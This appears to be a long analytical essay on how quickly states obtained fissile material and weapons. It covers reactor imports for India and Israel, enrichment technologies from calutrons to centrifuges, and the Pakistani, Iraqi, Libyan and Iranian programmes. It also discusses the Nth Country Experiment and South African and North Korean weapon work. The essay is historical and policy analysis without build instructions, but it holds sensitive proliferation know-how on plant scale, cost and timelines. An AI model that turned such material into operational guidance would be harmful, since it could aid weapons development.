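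If India had begun building its own reactor in 1955 and taken as long as it did with Dhruva, the reactor would have started up between 1963 and 1967. Allowing about two years to produce and separate 8 kg, India would have had enough plutonium between 1965 and 1969, at least three years before the weapons programme began in 1972, by Jo and Gartzke's dating. Canada's help may therefore not have brought the test forward at all. But quite possibly India could not have built such a reactor in the 1950s at any speed, given its trouble with heavy water twenty years later. In that case a purely Indian bomb would have come after 1974, perhaps long after.

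### Dimona

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that in 1958 Israel had only about two million people, an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor programme at Nahal Soreq. France then built it a reprocessing plant and a large reactor for making plutonium, both at Dimona. France also gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The help continued until 1965.

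Israel received much more help than India. Canada and the United States gave India a reactor, materials and training, but nobody gave it a bomb design. India and Israel probably both had their first plutonium in the mid-1960s, yet Israel had a device seven years before India's test. Israel's leaders wanted a bomb throughout, and they had a design from a country that had just tested a bomb.

If Israel had built its own reactor as fast as India built Dhruva, it would have had one between 1966 and 1970, two to eight years later than it did. Because Israel was not waiting for a political decision, its first bomb would probably have been delayed by most of that time, from 1967 to between 1969 and 1975. This estimate leaves out the reprocessing plant, which Israel would also have had to build alone, so buying from abroad may have saved more time than this.

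Plutonium was probably the pacing item in Israel, because French help gave the weapon designers a head start, while the reactor still had to be built and run to make the plutonium. The evidence is thinner than for Britain or China, since Israel has never announced a test or admitted having the bomb, and even the year of its first weapon is a guess. Jo and Gartzke put it in 1966, and Singh and Way in about 1971. Depending on the dates used, the bomb came two to nine years after the reactor started.

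French help also kept other governments from interfering. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but Kroenig writes that it had few options left by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far Israel had got. Miller writes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the agencies learned of the weapons programme a few years after it began and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s. A slower programme would have given the Americans more time to stop it.

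### Osirak, Taiwan and Yongbyon

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the late 1970s, and Italy helped with reprocessing from 1976. According to a Council on Foreign Relations post, Iraq probably intended to use the reactor for military purposes. Iranian aircraft attacked it in September 1980 without doing lasting damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had ever run, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

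Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret. According to Kroenig, it tried several methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, which Oak Ridge had used for the Hiroshima bomb. The CIA reported in 1983 that it had found no identifiable weapons programme. It judged that Iraq could get a bomb by the 1990s only if someone soon sold it a large reactor, so it was again watching for the wrong material. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. Even so, ten years after losing Osirak, Iraq still had too little fissile material for a bomb.

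Canada had supplied Taiwan with a working reactor of the same family as CIRUS, but Taiwan also needed a way to extract the plutonium on a useful scale. Jo and Gartzke date its weapons programme from 1967 to 1976, and it never built a bomb. France began to help it with reprocessing in 1975, but the United States objected. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop exports of reprocessing or enrichment technology to Taiwan, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Miller reports that in every case it blocked the sale wholly or partly, or won stricter inspections.

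From the late 1950s the Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, and in 1965 it completed a research reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea built its production reactor there itself, starting in 1980. The reactor followed a type that Britain had opened at Calder Hall in the 1950s and described in published papers. Because it used natural uranium and graphite, North Korea needed neither an enrichment plant nor imported heavy water.

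North Korea had its Yongbyon reactor running by about 1986, six years after construction began. Canada took five years to build CIRUS. If the comparison is with Yongbyon instead of Dhruva, importing a reactor saved India about a year and Israel two years at most. But the Yongbyon reactor was smaller than CIRUS, and its builders had twenty years of Soviet training. In 1955 India could not have copied the British reactor, as North Korea later did, because Britain had not yet built it.

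American satellites spotted North Korea's reactor under construction in 1982, but Washington realised only in 1984 that it was suited to making plutonium. In 1992 IAEA analysts concluded that the country had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. For much of the interval, it had frozen its plutonium work under a deal with the United States that promised it power reactors. As in India, the date of the first test is a poor guide to when the material was ready.

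### Does foreign help make a bomb more likely?

Case histories are biased because people write more about the states that succeeded. Kroenig therefore assembled data on 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He counted help as "sensitive" if a state received weapon designs, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or assistance with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but he did not count reactors. Twelve states had received sensitive help.

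Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb acquires it in a given year. The model controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. Sensitive help raised the chance by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 states with active weapons programmes, it raised the chance by 338%. When he matched each recipient with similar states that had received no help, the estimate rose to more than 1,200%.

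These numbers are imprecise. Kroenig's margin of error for the 711% result runs from about twice the chance to 28 times. Nine states acquired the bomb in his period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. The result remains statistically significant when any one of the three is left out, but Kroenig acknowledges that it loses significance when any two are.

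The count also depends on how Kroenig classifies each case. He leaves India off his list, although an American company designed its reprocessing plant. Including it would add a fourth success. He describes Egypt as a state that suppliers repeatedly turned away, yet lists it as receiving French reprocessing help from 1980. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and Kroenig's other research finds that they favour states with which they share an enemy. Such states already have strong reasons to want a bomb, and matching can correct for this only as far as the data measure those reasons.

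A higher yearly chance of getting the bomb implies a shorter average wait, but the model does not distinguish states that got the bomb sooner because of foreign help from states that would otherwise have given up. Without French help, Israel might have had a bomb in 1975 or none at all, and either case would raise the estimated effect of foreign help.

Kroenig found that countries that received help with building reactors were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He suggested that some had accepted civilian help in exchange for giving up weapons, the bargain at the centre of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

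Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. He counted more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, including agreements to train scientists and supply reactors. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann attributes the disagreement to how each study measures help. Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever received help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann added up all its agreements over time.

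In his thesis, each additional agreement raised a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its programme, and he calculates that its chance had risen by 88%. That figure is the sum of eight 11% increases, but in a hazard model the increases multiply, which would give about 130%.

Counting agreements gives a pact to exchange students the same weight as one for a reactor. West Germany, Japan and Italy each signed more than a hundred and never built a bomb, while India, which did, signed 39. Governments that already want a weapon may also seek civilian help. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but a count of treaties does not measure a government's secret intentions.

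His argument fits India in one respect. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom the thesis quotes, observed that Canadian and American help came before India had shown a strong interest in explosives. Buying a research reactor can lead a state's scientists and ministers to consider a bomb, and by the time they decide, the slowest part of the work may be finished. France had earlier followed the same course, but with reactors it had paid for itself.

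Other researchers doubt that the help matters that much. Alexander Montgomery, whose work Kroenig discusses, argues that recipients still struggle without the practical knowledge gained through long experience. Libya's case supports his argument, since it received enrichment equipment and a weapon design from Pakistan but gave up its programme without building a bomb. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, objects that such studies draw attention away from the role of nuclear supply in preventing proliferation.

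Miller agrees that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also makes one politically harder. Foreign companies, inspectors and intelligence agencies can watch the country more closely, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear power programmes and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun a power programme first, and he doubts that Iran belongs among the five. He finds no significant difference between countries with and without power programmes in how likely they were to start seeking the bomb or to get it.

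Miller counted power reactors, so his results do not apply directly to CIRUS, Dimona or Osirak, which produced no electricity. But his argument helps explain why Taiwan failed where Israel succeeded. Taiwan was building nuclear power stations and needed American goodwill to get fuel for them, while Israel had no nuclear power programme for the United States to threaten.

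## How did uranium enrichment shrink, and did programmes become faster?

India and Israel got their reactors because a foreign government agreed to build them. A state that wanted HEU in the 1950s had a harder problem, because the only proven enrichment plants were among the largest factories in the world. Centrifuges, which later replaced them, fit into an ordinary building and use about a fiftieth of the electricity. Pakistan nevertheless took about as long to make HEU with centrifuges as China had taken with the older technology. Iran took far longer, and Iraq and Libya never managed it with centrifuges. In these four countries, the smaller plants did not bring the shorter wait for material that might have made weapon work the longer job.

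### Calutrons and diffusion plants

U-235 and U-238 differ in mass by just over 1%. Engineers measure the effort of separating them in separative work units (SWU), which do not depend on the technology and so can be used to compare different kinds of plant.

The wartime electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium in machines called calutrons, which sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bent the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. The plant employed about 22,000 people at its peak in 1945, and its magnets needed so much metal that the project borrowed silver from the US Treasury to save copper. The Americans shut most of the plant down soon after the war because diffusion was cheaper.

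Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The first five nuclear powers all built diffusion plants. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who has studied the history of the centrifuge, writes that the American plant at Oak Ridge set the popular image of enrichment. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) describes about 12,000 workers at the plant's wartime peak and forty-four acres under one roof. By 1945 the plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

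South Africa enriched the uranium for its six bombs by a third method, an aerodynamic process that swirls uranium gas through fixed tubes so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, was much smaller than the Oak Ridge plants, but the process needs at least as much electricity as diffusion for the same amount of enrichment. The plant made its first HEU in 1978, seven or eight years after construction began. By then the government had already dug shafts for a nuclear test. A chemical accident stopped production from 1979 until 1981, a serious delay for a state that wanted only a few bombs. No other country has relied on the process for a weapon.

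### The machine the Americans gave up

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, first used a centrifuge to separate isotopes in 1934, working with chlorine. In 1941 the American government gave his work nearly four times as much money as it gave diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). The Manhattan Project's leaders, who had already dropped centrifuges from their production plans, stopped the research in 1944 because the machines kept breaking down.

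In the Soviet Union, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked with other captured scientists on a simpler centrifuge that ran reliably. After his release in 1956 he took the design to Europe and the United States, and he reproduced it at Beams's university between 1958 and 1960. All four Russian enrichment complexes started as diffusion plants and had switched to centrifuges by the time Bukharin (2004) surveyed them.

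Historians disagree about whether the Americans could have had a working centrifuge during the war. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, attribute the wartime failure to parts that engineers had not yet perfected. In a later article, which Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argues that the improvements used engineering ideas from before the Manhattan Project, so the obstacle was a design that Beams never developed far enough, a conclusion Wellerstein calls bold. If Kemp is right, the long wait for HEU in 1945 was partly due to the choice of technology, and a less costly plant might have been possible. Even so, the Americans might not have had a working centrifuge by 1945, since the Soviet team needed years to make its design reliable.

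The saving in electricity is well documented. Typical published figures are about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and about 50 for centrifuges, and a safeguards presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the same ratio. Wood and colleagues compare the power each kind of plant draws per square metre of floor. The last row in the table comes from a 1960 study by Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge's enrichment plants. The National Security Archive published the study in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

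| Measure | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | About 2,500 kWh | About 50 kWh |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |
| Power for a whole plant | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of megawatts | 4 megawatts for a small plant |

The third row is a looser comparison, because it sets a small centrifuge plant beside much larger diffusion plants.

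Kemp's best-known passage has the same weakness. After describing Oak Ridge, he writes that by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The blogger Milan (2025) quotes the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* as evidence of how far the technology has come. But Oak Ridge's diffusion plant had the capacity for many bombs a year, so the fair comparison is per SWU. On that basis the saving in electricity is about fiftyfold, not the many thousandfold suggested by comparing one generator with three times Detroit's electricity use.

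For a state that wanted only one bomb a year, however, the cafeteria-sized plant is the relevant one. Diffusion is hard to scale down because the gas has to pass through far more stages than in a centrifuge plant, and China's plant at Lanzhou was still a major industrial project even after China cut its size. Kemp's price covers only the plant, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment's minimum of hundreds of millions of dollars was for a whole bomb programme.

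Lasers might shrink enrichment further. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect one isotope and not the other, but no country has used it to make material for a bomb. Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that few people in the industry took notice when General Electric bought the rights to the Silex laser process in 2006, because decades of research had produced nothing commercial. By March 2026, local governments in Kentucky had given preliminary approval to tax incentives for Global Laser Enrichment's plan to use the process, according to a report linked in the American Nuclear Society's *BWXT's Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge*.

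### What the Americans expected from centrifuges

Zippe's work in Virginia alarmed the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American nuclear programme. Its staff thought centrifuges were a "slightly more attractive" route to a bomb than reactors, which needed more labour, uranium and special equipment and were harder to hide. One official estimated that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Time magazine quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee as saying that weapon-grade material was now within the reach of "not just a few but of many nations".

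Union Carbide analysts sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how many years each class would need to make HEU for a bomb using centrifuges. They revised the estimates in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, unaided | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
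| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6½ years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Pakistan | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

The estimates became longer even though the company had learned more about centrifuges. Starting in 1960, a team of at most 15 Union Carbide engineers learned in 15 months to make every component and to run a group of linked centrifuges at 80% efficiency. Part of the team's purpose was to judge how easily other countries could do the same, so its speed could have led the analysts to shorten their estimates. But the engineers started from the Soviet design that Zippe had reproduced and worked with the best-equipped nuclear industry in the world. A country without those advantages would first have to reach the team's starting point.

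By these figures, knowing what the Americans had done could save an industrial country three years and an intermediate one two years. In the Soviet project, the stolen plutonium design had saved perhaps a year or two of a four-year effort. Knowledge helped with centrifuges too, but the analysts thought it left most of the work to do. Even a highly industrial state with American knowledge would need five years for a small plant, as long as China took from the start of construction at Lanzhou to the first operation of its much larger plant.

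### Kemp's case that most states can do it alone

Kemp argues that these barriers have since disappeared. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". The basic centrifuge design of the 1960s has not changed and takes the same skill to make, but machine tools, education and published information have improved nearly everywhere. Ordinary factories can now make a centrifuge that required the best factories of 1960. His 2014 article concludes that nearly all states could build it without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop.

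He supports this with the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He says previously secret American and British government studies also support it. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts fourteen countries, out of 21 programmes, that succeeded with a "minimum of technical and human resources". The counts differ by one, probably because they treat a single programme differently, and this does not affect the conclusion.

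If Kemp is right, governments cannot prevent enrichment by controlling exports and should address the reasons states want a bomb. He would still keep the controls, which stop states from building the best centrifuges and from taking other routes to fissile material. Jenkins notes that they also slow a bomb programme, because it has to develop everything and solve its problems on its own.

His count of thirteen or fourteen successes shows that many countries can learn to make centrifuges, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a poorer and more isolated state could make enough HEU for a bomb. Italy and Sweden are among the states that developed centrifuges independently, but both had advanced industries and open contact with foreign science, and neither tried to make HEU for a weapon. Running a plant also takes much more than a working centrifuge. Union Carbide warned in 1960 that connecting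 large numbers of centrifuges would take much of the time, and that nobody was known to have run even two together.

Critics point to Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, says that these states could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on questionable purchases abroad. Kemp could answer that buying parts does not prove that a state could not make them, since buying may have looked quicker. The dispute therefore depends on what happened to the states that bought parts.

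### Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran

Pakistan is the only one of the four that got a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home. In 1976 he set up a plant at Kahuta with equipment from European suppliers. It probably made its first weapon-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s, five to nine years after he set it up. In 1964 Union Carbide had put Pakistan in its least developed class and estimated that a country in that class would need about nine years with outside help, which was reasonable and perhaps slightly long.

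Even then the centrifuges may not have supplied Pakistan's first bomb. According to the Washington Institute, China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough HEU for at least two bombs in the early 1980s, while seeking Pakistani centrifuge technology. If so, Pakistan could have had a bomb before Kahuta had made enough material for one. The United States might have been able to slow the plant, but it needed Pakistan as a Cold War ally, and the National Security Archive calls its efforts half-hearted.

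Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, alongside its much larger calutron programme. It made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it adapt an old Urenco design. Khan's network had offered to sell it centrifuge parts and drawings, but Iraq suspected a trap and refused. Iraq tested its machine just before the Gulf War in January 1991, three and a half years after starting, but it still had no centrifuge plant.

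Libya accepted a similar offer but never enriched uranium on any useful scale. In 2003 Britain and the United States persuaded its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. He says a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that export controls can make institutional weaknesses worse.

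Iran got its first drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987. It later told the IAEA that it first tested centrifuges with uranium gas in 1999. An opposition group revealed Iran's programme in August 2002, and inspectors later found traces of HEU that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 and resumed it in January 2006. That April, nineteen years after the first drawings arrived, it tested its first complete group of 164 linked centrifuges and made a tiny amount of low-enriched uranium.

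Diplomacy explains only about two of those years. The Iranian machines also performed badly for some time afterwards. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* calculated in 2012 that each was achieving about a third of the output that analysts had widely assumed for that model. More machines and better models eventually made up for this. By late May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three sites, according to Iran Watch. That September the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, PBS reported, which contained about ten times the agency's significant quantity of U-235.

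A shortage of material was therefore no longer keeping Iran from a bomb. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure, although Iran denied ever having one. Its slow progress before 2006 is evidence against the idea that centrifuges make enrichment quick, but politics better explains why it has not built a bomb since then. As of June 2026, military action had disabled its nuclear facilities, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, and the IAEA's board was still demanding access and an account of the uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026).

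### Why drawings were not enough

Alexander Montgomery's argument that recipients of nuclear technology also need practical experience fits the four cases fairly well. Pakistan and Iraq had help from people who had worked with centrifuges. Khan had spent years around the Urenco design, and Iraq's programme stalled until the Germans arrived. Iran and Libya mainly bought drawings and parts, and were the slowest. Even the American team of 1960 drew on a design that Zippe had brought to Virginia in person.

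Four programmes are too few to settle the question, and they differed in more than the source of their knowledge. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988 and worked in secret with limited foreign trade. Libya had very few engineers. Pakistan's government gave Khan money and a high priority. These differences could have produced the same ranking even if drawings were as useful as experienced people.

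Montgomery's argument is also compatible with much of Kemp's. If skill comes from doing the work, then a country with capable engineers can acquire it without help, as the independent programmes did, but a country without them cannot acquire it by buying equipment. They differ over how many countries have such engineers, and Kemp thinks nearly all do. Iran took twelve years to get from the first drawings to the first test with uranium, which suggests that even a country with a large population and many trained engineers may need much longer than Kemp's picture of a few dozen technicians implies.

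| State | Method | Work began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Calutrons, with diffusion | February 1943 | Enough HEU for a bomb, July 1945 | 2 years 5 months |
| China | Diffusion | Spring 1958 | First weapon-grade uranium, January 1964 | Under 6 years |
| South Africa | Aerodynamic | About 1970 | First HEU, 1978 | 7 to 8 years |
| Pakistan | Centrifuges | 1976 | First weapon-grade uranium, early to mid-1980s | 5 to 9 years |
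| Iraq | Centrifuges | Summer 1987 | A single machine tested by January 1991 | Unfinished after 3½ years |
| Iran | Centrifuges | 1987 | A little low-enriched uranium, April 2006 | 19 years |

These starting points are not strictly comparable, since the first three rows begin with construction and the last three include the time spent learning to make the machine. China also had Soviet equipment. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that the smaller technology gave states their material sooner.

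One reason programmes did not become faster is that smaller plants allowed different countries to try. In the 1940s only a government able to hire tens of thousands of workers could attempt enrichment, and the United States did so in a crash programme. Centrifuges made enrichment possible for states with less money and fewer engineers, which also had to hide the work and buy parts through intermediaries. A given country could probably have enriched uranium much faster in 1990 than in 1950, but the countries that actually tried took longer. Programmes have also lengthened in general, for reasons beyond enrichment.

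Centrifuges have probably saved the most time for states that were not building a bomb. Wood and colleagues point out that a plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make enough HEU for dozens of bombs a year, and that home enrichment would add less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power even if it cost three times the market price. A government can therefore build such a plant for its power stations at little extra cost and be well on the way to a bomb before deciding to have one, as France was with its first reactors.

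## With the material in hand, how long does the weapon take?

A government that already enriches uranium for its power stations still has to turn the material into a weapon, and estimates of how long that takes vary widely. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, provided they had the fissile material. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) found that others had repeated his remark without that condition. In 2005 Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Sagan also discusses a schedule of about four years, even for a state that already has a prototype enrichment plant.

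### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb using only published sources. The project was named after the "Nth country", the American term for whichever state might get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recently finished their doctorates. The National Security Archive has published the project's declassified records, from which government reviewers had removed most of the technical content.

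The physicists had to design a weapon that a small nation could make in small numbers and that would change how other countries treated that nation. They could use Livermore's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret by looking surprised. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

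The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft in December 1966, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. A US State Department notice described the result as a workable design by three physicists working part-time. Dobson later recalled that after their last briefing James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, told them their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

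The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment thought they could have submitted a uranium gun design "much sooner". They chose a plutonium implosion bomb because they expected it to be more efficient and easier to develop further, and because they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

Nautilus concludes that the experiment proved fissile material, not scientific know-how, to be the limiting factor, which is reasonable for a design on paper. Even at this leisurely pace, the physicists took about half the time that Britain and France each needed to get enough plutonium for one bomb. The project estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and identified plutonium as the major expense.

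But the team never had to build anything. They assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker, enough to make five to ten weapons a year. They considered the design credible without a test, but no air force had to accept it. The bomb would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, but not on a missile. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a state needs besides fissile material and physicists, including specialists in materials and electronics and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A small country might find those harder to assemble than a design team of three capable graduates.

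When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and he put the three graduates in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

### South Africa's bomb without uranium

South Africa built its first nuclear device before it had the fissile material for it. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives a chronology based on South African officials' accounts, inspectors' reports and other sources. In March 1971 the minister of mining authorised research on a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful uses such as mining. Construction of the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba began the same year.

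A small team began work on the mechanical parts in 1972. It tested a scale model in 1974 and a full-size one in 1976, using natural uranium instead of HEU. In 1977 the country's atomic energy board finished a device that lacked only its HEU, and workers finished the second of two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The board planned a rehearsal with depleted uranium in August 1977 and a real test in 1978.

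The real test never happened. A Soviet satellite spotted the site on 30 July 1977, and Moscow told Washington. Under foreign pressure, South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site. Engineers later scrapped the device.

Even without that pressure, South Africa could not have tested a bomb on schedule. The plant delivered its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978, but did not deliver enough for a bomb until November 1979. The first device was therefore ready more than two years before there was enough HEU for it. The HEU went into a second device, which the board had built in 1978. South Africa's designers plainly had not timed their work to match the plant's output, whereas Britain's may have. Of all the programmes, this is the clearest example of slack in the weapon work.

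In 1977 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues published *Swords from Plowshares*, an influential study that Sagan reviews. They listed South Africa among nine countries with full access to fissile material. They thought each could have a bomb within a year if it converted the material to metal, designed the weapon, made the parts and prepared the test at the same time. In fact, South Africa had the device that year but lacked the HEU.

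The 1977 date makes the weapon work look easier than it was. The board's second device was meant only for an underground demonstration, and no aircraft could have delivered it. Armscor, the state arms company, took over the design of later weapons in 1979. It was not confident enough that the board's device would explode when intended, or that it would not explode by accident.

Armscor built its first deliverable weapon in 1982, in April or December depending on the source, and its first fully approved production model in August 1987. It spent part of the time before 1982 waiting for HEU, because the accident at Valindaba had stopped production for two years. It then made roughly one bomb every 18 months, so it was getting HEU regularly, but its engineers still needed five more years to produce a model that met their own standards. By that standard, South Africa got its first weapon almost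 eight years after it had enough material.

### Libya's drawings

Libya had the opposite problem. It received drawings for a weapon it could not have built. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network gave it documents on how to design and make a bomb in late 2001 or early 2002, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya said it never did any work on them, and inspectors found no sign that it had. They also concluded that the country could not have designed or made the components.

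Libya had no fissile material for a weapon either. Its officials turned down Khan's centrifuges in 1984 because they thought the technology too demanding. They later changed their minds, but Libya did not successfully test its first single centrifuge until 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a better model, but the suppliers sent parts without rotors. Libya never put uranium into any of its centrifuges, and it gave up the programme in December 2003.

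Libya's case is weak evidence about how long weapon work takes, because the programme ended within two years of receiving the documents. At most, it shows that drawings alone bring a state no closer to a bomb if it has neither the material nor people who can use the drawings. The Los Angeles Times (2008) quoted the analyst David Albright as saying that Khan's network was also ready to send experts when Libya gave up. Nobody knows whether their help would have been enough.

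### Skills that nobody wrote down

The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) gave the best-known argument that drawings are not enough to build a weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words, just as a person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. If every experienced weapon designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb instead of just copying it. Frank had made a similar point at the Livermore briefings in the 1960s, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

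*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi from the same year, gives historical examples. Early in the Manhattan Project, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Soviet designers took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs's description, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy it, took longer still and ended up with a noticeably different design.

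The Soviet and British totals are poor evidence for this argument, because they include the time both countries spent making plutonium. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four and a half months after making its first plutonium metal, so learning unwritten skills cannot have delayed it much after that. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium took a massive effort, but they do not separate that effort from the work on the bomb. The British case also fits their argument poorly, since a team that included people from Los Alamos still worked for more than five years.

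Their main claim is that each new group of designers has to learn the craft for itself. If so, this learning determines how long weapon work takes, but it delays the first bomb only if it takes longer than making the material. Fissile material could therefore still be the pacing item. They also concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did so to some extent.

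North Korea is a better example of skill lagging behind material. By its first test, on 9 October 2006, it had separated 40 to 50 kg of plutonium, enough for six to eight bombs, according to *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (Hecker, 2006). Hecker, a Stanford researcher, visited the country three weeks after the test.

North Korea had told China to expect an explosion of about 4 kilotons. Seismic measurements put the yield between 0.2 and 1 kiloton. American intelligence put it below 1 kiloton, and Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, found the public data consistent with that. According to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*, the first tests of seven earlier nuclear powers had ranged from about 9 to 60 kilotons.

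The explosion was therefore at most a quarter as strong as planned, and a shortage of plutonium cannot explain this. Hecker could not tell whether the engineers had tried an advanced design, small enough for a missile, or a simple one with a deliberately low yield to keep the blast inside the tunnel. He thought the simple design more likely. Chinese nuclear specialists told him that the test was "successful, but not perfect", and that reaching 1 kiloton after aiming for 4 was "not bad for a first test". North Korea tested again in 2009, and Sagan writes that most observers considered that test a success.

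Weak weapon work may have delayed North Korea's first reliable bomb by two and a half years, if the 2009 test counts as that bomb. It did not necessarily delay the first explosion, because politics strongly influenced when that took place. North Korean officials told Hecker that they had tested in response to American pressure. The supply of material also affects how fast designers learn. Hecker expected North Korea to hold few tests because it had so little plutonium, so its engineers would have fewer chances to find out what had gone wrong.

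### A schedule with 196 tasks

*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) lists the tasks needed to get from uranium ore concentrate to a first small batch of bombs. It estimates the time, labour, energy and money each task would take, and calculates how soon a state could finish. Sagan reports that the list has 196 tasks and that the batch is six weapons.

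| Starting point | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Ore concentrate, normal pace | 338 weeks (6½ years) |
| Ore concentrate, crash programme | 260 weeks (5 years) |
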